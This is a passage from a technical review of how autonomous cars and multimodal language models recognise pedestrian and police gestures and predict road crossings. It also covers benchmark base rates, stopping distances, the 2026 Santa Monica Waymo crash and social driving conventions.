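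### Waves, thanks and raised palms

Pedestrians have no official list of signals, so Mahdi and colleagues sorted common gestures into four classes: "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture". They took 180 clips from a German collection of acted gestures, cropped them to show only the pedestrian, and extracted joint positions in much the same way as RSC-GestureNet does. From these they calculated 76 features, such as the average height of each hand, the distance between the hands and hand speed. They then classified the clips with a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

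The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time using positions alone, 67 per cent using movement alone and 87 per cent using both. It correctly identified every clip that contained no gesture. "Stop" was again the hardest class, with accuracy rising from 59 per cent using positions alone to 71 per cent using both. These percentages fit a test set of 54 clips, about 17 of them showing "stop". If so, the improvement on "stop" amounts to two clips.

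The classifier confuses "stop" with "thank and greet" because both can involve a raised hand. This matters because a pedestrian raising a hand in thanks may be happy for the car to go, while one signalling "stop" may be about to step out.

The test was also easier than recognising gestures on a real street. Mahdi and colleagues trimmed the clips to the frames that contain the gesture, left out gestures with unclear meanings, and kept only movements that matched their definitions. The most useful feature was the speed of the left hand, which they attribute to the side of the road where the pedestrians stood. If that is right, the classifier might need retraining for countries that drive on the left.

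### Testing multimodal language models on gestures

A gesture classifier can only choose from a fixed set of classes, and no existing set includes the bus driver's warning. A multimodal language model is trained on far more text and images, so it might interpret an unfamiliar gesture from general knowledge. This is why researchers test such models zero-shot, but the results so far are poor.

Bossen and colleagues filmed eight clips, each one to four seconds long, of one actor gesturing in front of a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. They cut the clips into eight-frame pieces, each about a quarter of a second long, and used three models to sort them into nine classes. VideoLLaMA3 had an F1 score of 0.39, Qwen2 0.17 and VideoLLaMA2 0.14. Captions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70 when converted into the same classes. Qwen2 labelled 56 of the 62 pieces "stop", and VideoLLaMA2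 labelled 53 of them "hail", the gesture for a taxi.

The human score is low because a quarter of a second is too short to show most gestures. In one clip, the actor pushes both palms back and forth to tell the driver to reverse. A licensed driver who saw part of it wrote that the person seemed to be signalling to stop or slow down, and Qwen2 and VideoLLaMA2 also answered "stop". The drivers also had an advantage over the models because they knew the whole video and its title. With eight clips and one actor, the F1 scores are too rough to rank the models, but the small sample does not easily explain why the models kept repeating one answer.

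Bossen then filmed 118 more clips outdoors, in a car park, with one person between 1 and 20 metres away. This time VideoLLaMA3 was given whole clips and scored an F1 of 0.05. Bossen also drew the person's skeleton onto the video and added a written description of where the face and hands were. F1 stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, and accuracy never rose above 10 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The model's output was mostly "idle" or "attention". The classes differed from those in the indoor test, so the fall from 0.39 can't be attributed to distance alone.

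In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 346 real street-video clips of encounters between pedestrians and vehicles and found only 23 with an explicit gesture to the vehicle. They added 23 clips in which pedestrians only looked at the vehicle and 23 in which they did neither. In January 2025 they showed GPT-4o frames from each clip and asked it to score the clip 1 for a clear gesture to the vehicle, 0 for none, and 0.5 if it was unsure. They asked in three different ways and took the majority answer.

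GPT-4o was wrong or unsure about 21 of the 23 clips with gestures and 26 of the 46 without. Always answering "no gesture" would have been right on all 46 clips without gestures. Tran and colleagues rewatched the 21 gesture clips and judged 16 of the gestures subtle or quick, such as a wave at waist height, a hand holding a shopping bag or a brief nod. One labelled nod was so slight that the researcher couldn't find it after repeated viewing. The other five gestures were plainer, including a hand above the shoulder and open palms with the fingers spread.

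The model's written reasons often mention the surroundings. At a marked crossing, it tended to treat a gesture as unnecessary because pedestrians already had priority. When people walked close to the car or looked at it, the model often inferred an interaction that wasn't there. Tran and colleagues caution that such explanations can be hallucinated, and they set out to find the causes of errors rather than measure performance. Their test asked only whether there was a gesture to the vehicle, so it does not show whether GPT-4o would have understood what the gesture meant.

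*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested whether a model could go beyond recognising a gesture and choose the right response to it. The study paired each of 600 photographs, covering six hand gestures, with eight written situations, such as "on a lane of a road with vehicles in motion" or a living room. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop immediately, slow down and pay attention, call for help, do nothing, or check with a human because the evidence is insufficient. An open palm, for example, calls for an immediate stop in moving traffic, more caution at a crosswalk where the car has already stopped, and no response in the living room.

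In a test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o named 98.4 per cent of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3 per cent of the time. Telling it in words which gesture was shown raised this to 56.2 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer for each situation, without using the picture, would have scored 58.3 per cent. On the two road situations, GPT-4o scored 48 and 56 per cent. In this test, its difficulty was mostly in deciding how to respond to gestures it had already recognised.

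The models also made opposite errors. In 20 per cent of all cases GPT-4o recognised the gesture but did nothing, or asked a human, when it should have acted, and in 3 per cent it acted when it shouldn't have. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL the figures were 2 and 33 per cent. The models should have checked with a human in a quarter of the cases, but four of the five almost never did. A car relying on any of those four would get a definite instruction even when the picture didn't support one.

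The 53 per cent is approximate for several reasons. The research team agreed the answer key among themselves and didn't test how often other people would agree with it. Since all 100 photographs of a gesture share one answer per situation, the test contains only 48 separate judgements, and the margin of error on GPT-4o's score runs from 40 to 66 per cent. The model saw still photographs of the gestures and read about the road instead of seeing it. Some answers also depend more on where the person is than on the gesture. For example, the expected response to a thumbs-up from someone in a live traffic lane is to slow down, which is sensible because a person is standing in the road.

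All the language models in these four studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Even *SafeGesture*, from August 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from two years earlier. Current models would very likely do better, especially at choosing a response. It is less clear how much better they would be at seeing a small wave from a moving car. When Kelly and colleagues gave recent models questions that most people find easy, most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

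The tests also leave the same gaps, whichever models they use:

| Test | Is it a gesture? | What does it mean? | Does the person mean this car? | Does the person have authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, all are officers |
| Mahdi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bossen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only in clips with two signals | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the first question | No |
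| Kim and colleagues | No, every picture shows one | Yes | No | No |

### Whom to obey

An officer at a busy junction often gives two instructions at once, stopping one stream of traffic with one hand and waving another through with the other. Two of the clips by Bossen and colleagues show this, with "stop" for the car and "pass" or "drive" for others. A system that recognises both gestures correctly can still follow the one meant for other traffic.

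Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, argue that images alone often don't show whom an officer is addressing. Human drivers usually know because the officer faces them and blows a whistle or shouts at the same moment. They propose that cars listen for whistles, horns and sirens, and turn shouted words such as "stop" and "back up" into text. When the signals are unclear, they would have the car slow down, yield or ask the driver to take over, and they don't suggest using sound to justify bolder manoeuvres. The proposal is reasonable but untested, because Greer and colleagues had no sound recordings from outside the car. Their evidence that vision falls short comes from the earlier test with eight indoor clips, reported in a paper Greer co-wrote.

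Authority is harder still. Bossen set out to study what a car should do when people give conflicting signals, for example when an officer points left and a civilian points right. The thesis states the problem as a choice of the best action a* from the possible ones:

a* = the action a with the highest value of f(a | P)

P is the list of people in view, each with an authority and a gesture, such as (officer, left) and (civilian, right). The function f has to express who outranks whom. Bossen drafted these rules for it:

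1. The car stops for any solid obstacle, whatever anyone signals.
2. A "stop" from anyone outranks every other gesture.
3. Otherwise the order is police officer, firefighter, person in a safety vest, civilian.
4. In a real dilemma, the driver decides.

Obeying a "stop" gesture regardless of the person's rank is the cautious choice, because a civilian who shouts and waves may have seen a child behind a van. But it lets anyone halt the car for as long as they like, a problem Bossen avoids by assuming that all gestures are sincere. Clothing is also an unreliable guide to rank, because anyone can buy a safety vest, and a car-park attendant may have authority inside a theme park but none on the road outside.

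Bossen also hoped that a model could learn the ranking by watching whom drivers obey, and tested the idea on pictures of the cast of the television series *Friends*. Each character got a random number in place of a gesture, and a fixed ranking of the characters decided whose number counted as the driver's action. When two characters had the same number, there was no way to tell which of them the driver had obeyed. The same problem arises on a street when an officer and a bystander both wave the car on.

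To test real conflicts, Bossen and three others filmed 38 clips with cameras facing in four directions and people playing officers and civilians. The driver in each clip decided what to do without following the rules, so the "right" answer is what one person did, and a model that chose something safer could be marked wrong. Bossen never ran the decision test, which would have checked whom the models obeyed, because the language models couldn't read the gestures well enough for the results to be meaningful. The project turned to trying to improve the models.

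### Gestures on the road

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is the main example of a product whose maker says it responds to gestures. Bossen describes a video from the YouTube channel Dirty Tesla in which the car stopped for a woman who had walked up to the road. She pointed at a parked car to show that she was only going to get into it, and the Tesla drove on. The channel's owner asked whether the system had understood her or had only registered that she wasn't crossing. Tesla reposted the video with the comment that the car was "taking their gestures into account before proceeding".

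That comment doesn't settle the owner's question, because the woman's position and her own intention would explain the car's behaviour just as well. Dirty Tesla and another channel then ran informal tests in which people approached or crossed the road, sometimes signalling "stop" and sometimes not. The car sometimes reacted to them, but in the same way whether or not they gestured. When someone stood in the road and waved the car forward, it didn't respond. One of the tests used version 12.4.1 of the software, which Tesla has since replaced, so the tests are poor evidence about the current system. But they show that such a claim can be checked by keeping the person's position and movement the same and changing only the gesture.

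Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its driverless cars obeyed an officer directing traffic, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and was then in a collision. One report puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, and another at 3,871.

The car needed to remember the officer's instruction. It had already read the signal and acted on it, so a more accurate pose model would not have addressed this failure. In Bossen's formula, the car chooses its action based on a list of the people it can see. If a passing lorry hides the officer, the officer drops off the list, and the best action becomes whatever the lights and lane markings call for. RSC-GestureNet's window covers only 2.1 seconds, so after a longer interruption it would no longer contain the officer's last signal. If the model then output "inactive", the planner would proceed as if nobody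 were directing traffic.

An officer who is out of sight is still in charge of the junction, so an instruction should stand until the officer gives a new signal, walks away or hands over to a colleague, or until the car clears the area under the officer's control. The car therefore has to recognise an officer who reappears from behind a lorry as the same person. It also has to represent the fact that an officer is controlling the junction separately from any arm position.

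How long a car should keep following an instruction after losing sight of the officer also depends on the instruction. Obeying an old "stop" usually just causes a delay. Obeying an old "go" is more dangerous, because the officer may have changed the signal while hidden and released the cross traffic. But a car that drops the "go" halfway through the junction may stop in the path of that traffic. A careful design might let a "go" expire quickly while the car is still at the line, but let a car that has already entered the junction finish crossing at low speed. It might also ask a remote human if the officer doesn't reappear.

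None of the tests described above would have caught the problem. The closest is Li and colleagues' test, which suppresses the data for the officer's shoulders, elbows and wrists, but the officer's body stays in view and the correct answer is always the current signal. A suitable test would hide the officer completely for one, three and ten seconds, sometimes change the signal while the officer is hidden, and score what the car does during that time.

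## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Most people give no explicit signal before they cross a road, so a car usually has to judge their intentions from how they stand, move and look. Researchers treat this as either path prediction, which forecasts where a person will be at each moment over the next few seconds, or intention prediction, which estimates only whether the person is about to step into the road.

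Predicting a pedestrian's path and predicting whether they will cross give much the same answer for someone walking steadily along the pavement, but the answers can differ for someone standing at the kerb. Researchers usually score a predicted path by its average distance from the real one. A forecast that everyone at the kerb will stay there scores well, because most people do stay for the next few seconds, but it misses every person who steps out. Testing yes-or-no predictions of crossing reveals those misses.

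The standard tests compare a model's answer with what the person went on to do, so they do not measure intention directly. A woman who wanted to cross but held back because the car kept coming counts as not crossing. Her decision depended partly on the driver, so a model that predicts it correctly has also predicted something about the driver.

### The JAAD and PIE datasets

Most of this research uses two public collections of video from cameras mounted in cars. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 videos from North America and Eastern Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has six hours of video from Toronto, with frame-by-frame labels for 1,842 pedestrians. JAAD comes in two versions. JAAD-beh covers 686 people who crossed or looked as though they wanted to, and JAAD-all adds 2,100 people who did not cross.

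In the usual set-up, a model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the person will cross. The clip ends one to two seconds before an "event". For people who cross, the event is the first frame of the crossing, and for everyone else it is the last frame in which they are visible. Researchers therefore choose the clip by counting back from a known event. A car on the road has no such marker and must make predictions continuously, mostly about people who won't start crossing any time soon.

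One to two seconds is also short notice, because a car at 50 km/h covers less ground in two seconds than it needs for a gentle stop. A correct prediction two seconds ahead leaves room for firm braking, but one made a second ahead may only reduce the speed of a collision.

Models draw on five main kinds of cue:

- the person's position in the image, given as a box around the body
- behaviour, such as walking or standing, looking at the car, or nodding
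- body pose
- the car's own speed
- the layout, including crosswalks, traffic lights and the number of lanes

The car's speed can mislead a model that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. People drove the cars that recorded the JAAD and PIE datasets, and drivers slow down when they see someone about to step out. A model that learns to predict crossing from the car slowing down is therefore partly copying the driver's judgement. In an automated car, the speed would instead reflect the system's own earlier decision.

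### A trained model, step by step

*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) presents MFT, a small model with under a million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its input is a list of facts about each video frame, not the video itself. The facts fall into four groups: the pedestrian's behaviour, the pedestrian's position, the car's motion and the surroundings.

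The model first converts each group into 128 numbers per frame, and adds one extra entry to each group to serve as a running summary. It then applies attention, the operation that RSC-GestureNet uses to link an officer's joints:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
output = weights × V

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the same sequence, and d is the length of each entry. The weights add up to 1 and set how much each entry draws on every other entry. In this step, the summary of the behaviour group might draw mostly on the frames in which the pedestrian turned to look at the car.

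Next, the four summaries and a fifth entry representing the whole scene exchange information in the same way. This lets the model treat a glance at the car differently depending on whether there is a crosswalk. The model then updates each group's summary, which now includes information from the other groups, by using that group's 16 frames again, and combines the results in the whole-scene entry. A final small network uses that entry to predict whether the pedestrian will cross.

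In one published example, a person stands still in front of a crosswalk and looks at the car. MFT correctly predicted that the person would cross, whereas a forecast based on speed alone would have predicted that they would stay on the kerb.

To judge the scores, it helps to know how many people in each test crossed. Precision, recall and accuracy together imply that share:

share who cross = (1 − accuracy) / [ recall × (1/precision − 1) + (1 − recall) ]

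The term in square brackets is the number of mistakes per pedestrian who actually crossed, with false alarms first and misses second. For JAAD-beh, the formula gives 0.262 / (0.277 + 0.143), or about 62 per cent. The last column below shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, regardless of the video.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share who cross | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
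|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-beh | 74% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 62% | 62% |
| JAAD-all | 93% | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 18% | 82% |
| PIE | 90% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 28% | 72% |

Most pedestrians in JAAD-beh cross, so always answering "crossing" would score an F1 of 0.77, close to MFT's 0.80. MFT does much better than a fixed answer on the other two datasets, but at least two other models beat it on PIE, one with 94 per cent accuracy.

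Li, Zhong and Müller also removed groups of cues and retrained the model. With position alone, accuracy fell to 60 per cent on JAAD-beh, 72 on JAAD-all and 75 on PIE, no better than always giving the same answer on the first two datasets. Removing any one of the other groups lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The largest drop came from removing the car's speed on PIE, which raises concern about how much the model relies on the human driver's behaviour.

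A second concern is that the facts MFT receives are the datasets' labels, which people produced by watching the video. A person has therefore already done the difficult work of recognising, for example, that a pedestrian is looking at the car. Li, Zhong and Müller argue that a car or a roadside camera could produce the same facts with separate recognition software, and they plan to test this. Until someone does, MFT's scores show how well a model can combine cues that have already been recognised perfectly, so comparing it with models that work from raw images favours MFT. Its answer time of 23 milliseconds also excludes the time needed for recognition.

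When the researchers had the model predict two to three seconds ahead, accuracy fell to 68 per cent on JAAD-beh, 88 per cent on JAAD-all and 85 per cent on PIE. On JAAD-all, recall fell much more than accuracy, from 0.99 to 0.69, so the model went from missing one in a hundred pedestrians who crossed to missing nearly one in three. These misses matter because a car at town speeds could still stop gently with two to three seconds' notice.

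### Language models on the same videos

A multimodal language model needs no training on crossings, so it might cope better with unfamiliar streets. The earliest test, *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), gave OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4V ten frames for each pedestrian in JAAD-beh, along with box positions and a text prompt. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) reports that GPT-4V reached 57 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.65, while trained models in the same comparison reached between 51 and 70 per cent accuracy.

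OmniPredict (2024) used the newer GPT-4o and added the car's speed and the scene around the pedestrian as inputs. Its prompt asked the model to act as an autonomous vehicle with a front-facing camera. Accuracy on JAAD-beh rose to 67 per cent, but F1 stayed at 0.65.

In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (July 2025), Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang tested whether better prompts would improve a model's predictions. They drew a red box round the pedestrian in each of 16 frames and first asked only whether the pedestrian in the box intended to cross the street. They then told the model to observe posture, limbs and body orientation, and finally added the car's speed, either as a number, as a description such as "slowing down", or as a change over a stated time.

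For each layer they wrote 13 versions, had ChatGPT rephrase them over 40 rounds, and kept the ones that scored best on 365 labelled examples. On those examples, the simplest prompts gave 54 per cent accuracy. Adding posture raised this to 62 per cent, adding a speed figure raised it to 64, and adding a sentence describing how the speed had changed raised it to 72. Prompts that broke the problem into steps did well, while those with vague words such as "feel" and "tendency" did badly.

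With the best prompts, GPT-4V scored 74 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.66 on JAAD, 81 per cent and 0.73 on PIE, and 74 per cent and 0.68 on FU-PIP, a dataset that concentrates on busy junctions. Azarmi and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the language models outperform conventional ones. On PIE, the best trained model did much better than GPT-4V, with 91 per cent and 0.84, and on FU-PIP the two did almost equally well. On JAAD, GPT-4V had higher accuracy, but several trained models had a higher F1.

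The comparison also isn't like for like, because GPT-4V had to predict only 16 frames ahead, about half a second, whereas the usual set-up requires predictions one to two seconds ahead. The test was not strictly zero-shot either, since labelled examples were used to choose the prompt. JAAD supplied only 126 test samples, so a score of 74 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Zambare and colleagues' BF-PIP (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a continuous half-second clip from JAAD-beh instead of separate frames. The prompt gave the model the role of a car with a dashboard camera and listed five reasoning steps: track the person's movement, check posture, consider whether the car is slowing, look at crosswalks and traffic, then decide. The model had to answer in one word, "crossing" or "not-crossing", for the moment one second after the clip ended.

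The best version, with a box drawn on the video and the car's speed in the prompt, scored 73 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.80. Zambare and colleagues call this a new state of the art. The best of the trained models in their comparison reached 70 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.81. Without the speed, accuracy fell to 64 per cent. Speed was the most useful addition, as it was in the prompts of Azarmi and colleagues, so the same doubt about the human driver applies.

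BF-PIP's precision was 0.96, which seems remarkable until one works out how many people in its test crossed. The formula gives about 80 per cent, so always answering "crossing" would have beaten the system on both accuracy and F1. The same calculation for the other tests on JAAD shows how much the mix varied:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Implied share who cross | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
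|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2023 | 57% | 0.65 | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, OmniPredict | 67% | 0.65 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4V, best prompts | 74% | 0.66 | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BF-PIP | 73% | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| MFT, trained | 74% | 0.80 | 62% | 62% |

These shares are estimates from rounded scores, and they assume that each paper's precision and recall describe the people who cross. If some papers averaged these scores over both classes, their shares would change. Even so, the shares differ too much for a ranking by accuracy or F1 to mean much.

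AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is a fairer measure than accuracy because it doesn't depend on how many people cross. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. BF-PIP scored about 0.77, against 0.70 for both the best trained model in its comparison and MFT, so Gemini may have been better than its accuracy suggests. But if the test had one pedestrian per clip, only about 25 of its 126 pedestrians stayed on the kerb, which is a small sample for this claim.

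Some clips may also have been easy. In the example Zambare and colleagues print, Gemini's stated reason for predicting a crossing is that the pedestrian has already started walking onto the marked crosswalk. Recognising a crossing that has begun is useful to a car, but it is much easier than predicting one.

### From the pedestrian's own viewpoint

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, June 2026) uses video from the pedestrian's viewpoint instead of the vehicle's. The video was recorded in virtual reality while people walked through a space shared with automated shuttles. The models received two seconds of video and had to predict whether the pedestrian would cross or yield in the next second. The researchers cut the recordings into 6,047 samples and kept about 30% of them for testing, with no participant in both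 the training and test sets.

The models had to predict the wearer's most likely action in the next second. Without training on this task, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right 63 per cent of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.58. Always answering "yield" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. A conventional network trained on the same video reached 73 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.72. Prompting the language model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to between 57 and 59 per cent and raised its answer time from a third of a second to between two and four seconds. In one failure, the model's reasoning described a shuttle as moving and already past, when it had stopped for the pedestrian.

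Training changed the result. Li, Su and colleagues used a method that leaves the model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so training them adjusts far fewer numbers than training the full model. After this training, a small Qwen model scored 78 per cent and a model already trained on first-person video scored 79, with macro-F1 slightly lower. These scores are directly comparable with the conventional network's, because all the models used the same clips, the same split and only video. Adding the wearer's eye movements and walking speed raised the small Qwen model's score to roughly 83 per cent, but the conventional network was not given those cues.

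The study suggests that a language model's general knowledge is an advantage only after training on the task, which helps to explain the weak results from car cameras. Its scores don't carry over to a car, though, because a car has no access to the pedestrian's eyes. The labels were also based on whether the wearer kept walking above a set speed, so current speed is a strong clue to the answer. The language models were small enough to run on modest hardware. The largest current models would probably do better without training, but a car couldn't wait for a slow one to answer.

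### Why most alarms would be false

Test sets contain many people who cross, because a set with almost none would be hard to learn from. On a real street, a car passes many people who are waiting for a bus, talking or looking at a phone. If 1 in 100 people at the kerb steps out, and a detector is right 90 per cent of the time both for people who step out and for people who don't, only about 1 in 12 of its predictions that someone will step out will be correct.

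Of 1,000 people, 10 step out and the detector catches 9 of them. The other 990 stay put, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm for 99. That makes 108 alarms, of which 9 are true, or about 8 per cent. In general, with base rate b, the share of people who step out:

share of alarms that are true = (recall × b) / [ recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b) ]

The published models would be much less precise on a street where only 1 per cent of pedestrians cross. BF-PIP's precision of 0.96 was measured in a test where about 80 per cent of people crossed. If it detected the same share of crossers and wrongly flagged the same share of non-crossers on such a street, only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Under the same assumptions, MFT's precision of 0.73 on JAAD-all would fall to about 0.11.

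A true-alarm rate of 8 per cent would be intolerable if every alarm caused an emergency stop, since the car would brake hard for nothing about eleven times for each real crosser. It is less of a problem if the alarm only makes the car ease off. With p as the probability that the person steps out, slowing is worth it when

p > cost of a needless slowdown / (cost of a needless slowdown + cost of a miss)

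If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should slow whenever the probability of crossing exceeds about 0.1 per cent, so an alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time is more than enough reason to slow. Hard braking needs stronger evidence because it does more harm when the alarm is false. A probability is more useful to a planner than a yes-or-no output, because the planner can slow a little when the probability is small and brake firmly when it is large.

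The base rate also depends on the place. With the same 90 per cent detector, half of all alarms would be true where 1 person in 10 steps out, and 90 per cent would be true where half the people do, as at a busy crosswalk. The time and place, such as 8.30 am outside a school, may therefore be as useful for prediction as any one person's posture.

### What a lower speed buys

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

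stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the rate of braking. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 1.4 m | 3.7 m |
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |

A car at 25 mph that reacted instantly would still need 8.9 metres to stop, more than a car at 17 mph with the half-second delay. Slowing early can therefore matter more than reacting fast. It also helps when a pedestrian is not yet visible to any camera and a model has no clip to score.

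### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV.

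The car braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that didn't require an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services. Santa Monica police say she crossed away from the crosswalk and a crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

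The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children, and whether it obeyed posted speed limits.

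The NTSB placed the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph one, so the car was within the limit when it hit the girl at 17 mph. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, an earlier account of a visit to the site, argues that the car was speeding because the limit in front of the school is 15 mph. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone, which it would have left less than two seconds before the crash.

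Waymo defends its car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying it detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact speed strongly affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt, so if the model is right, the car's faster reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

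Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison. He points out in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts when the child becomes visible, so it ignores anything a driver should have done earlier. He thinks the right comparison is with a "careful and competent" driver who slows down on seeing a chaotic school drop-off. Such a driver would have avoided the panic stop or taken another route, he told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

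A rough calculation connects the two arguments. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, a human who hits the girl at 14 mph rather than 6 mph would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. If the human's total delay is half a second, the girl would have appeared about 5 metres ahead of the car. A human with the same delay but travelling at 12 mph would have stopped in about 4.7 metres, just short of her.

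The Waymo car's margin was even smaller. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph over some distance would have stopped completely in that distance from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²). These figures assume that the girl ran out at the same distance from the car, though a slower car would have been somewhere else at that moment. They do show that a car could combine Waymo's quick reaction with Koopman's early caution, and that such a car would have had room to spare.

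Whether the car should have been going slower depends on what was knowable before the crash, and a good deal was. The car had just let a passenger out at the school, and anyone looking along the street could have seen the queue of vehicles that might hide a child. A fair reply on Waymo's behalf is that many human drivers don't slow down enough near schools, and a standard that few people meet is a poor test of whether the car is safer than the traffic it replaces. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats the attentive driver and the careful driver as two different standards, the second of them stricter. A measurement of how fast people drive past that school at drop-off would help, but neither Waymo nor Koopman gives one. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the regulator, has asked Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she ran out.

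Neither JAAD-style intention models nor gesture recognition would have addressed this case, because no pedestrian was visible until the last moment. The car needed to estimate how likely it was that a child was behind the vehicles and set its speed accordingly.

As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have given a probable cause, and the regulator does not appear to have announced the outcome of its investigation. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a separate recall query in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations.

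## Following social driving conventions

A social driving convention is an unwritten expectation among road users about who goes, who waits and how they signal it. Unlike traffic laws and officers' hand signals, a convention has no legal force and works only because drivers expect one another to follow it. The same practice can be law in one place and convention in another. For example, drivers in many countries take turns where a lane ends, one car from each lane, which is known as zipper merging. German traffic law requires it, but in much of the United States it is a courtesy, and some drivers refuse to let in a car that has used the closing lane to its end.

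Conventions also settle cases that the law leaves open. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right. When four cars arrive at once, every driver has someone on the right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. In practice, one driver nods or starts to roll, and the others let that car go. A driver waiting to turn across heavy traffic often edges forward to claim the next gap. Oncoming drivers understand this signal, though no law defines it, and some leave room.

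The meaning of flashing headlights depends on the country. Many British drivers flash to mean "after you", although the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use, tells them to flash only to make others aware of their presence. In parts of continental Europe, a flash more often means "I'm not stopping". An autonomous car that had learned the British meaning could pull out in front of an Italian driver who was signalling that they would not stop.

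### Why the best move depends on what others expect

Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Going first is worth 3 to a driver, going second is worth 1, a standoff in which both wait is worth 0, and a collision costs 100. If a driver thinks the other will wait with probability p, then

value of going = 3p − 100(1 − p)
value of waiting = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

Going is the better choice only when p is above 101/104, or about 97 per cent. Each driver's best move depends on what the other will do, so neither can work it out from the road alone. A convention solves this problem. If one driver flashes their headlights and both interpret the flash the same way, each can be nearly certain of the other's next move.

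If people know that a driverless car always waits, their best move is always to go first, and the car may be stuck for a long time. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* cites studies in which people took advantage of automated cars in this way. In its own driving simulator experiment, people valued their options differently when they believed the other car was automated. The difference appeared in their brain activity and only partly in how they drove.

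A car can also break a convention while driving legally and safely. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* gives the example of an automated car that changes lanes on a freeway with ample room, but in front of a driver who is approaching much faster. That driver has to brake and feels blocked, even if they were speeding. The resulting annoyance can lead either driver to do something dangerous.

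### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person values someone else's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built it into a car's decision-making. It takes the form of an angle, φ:

value of an action = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

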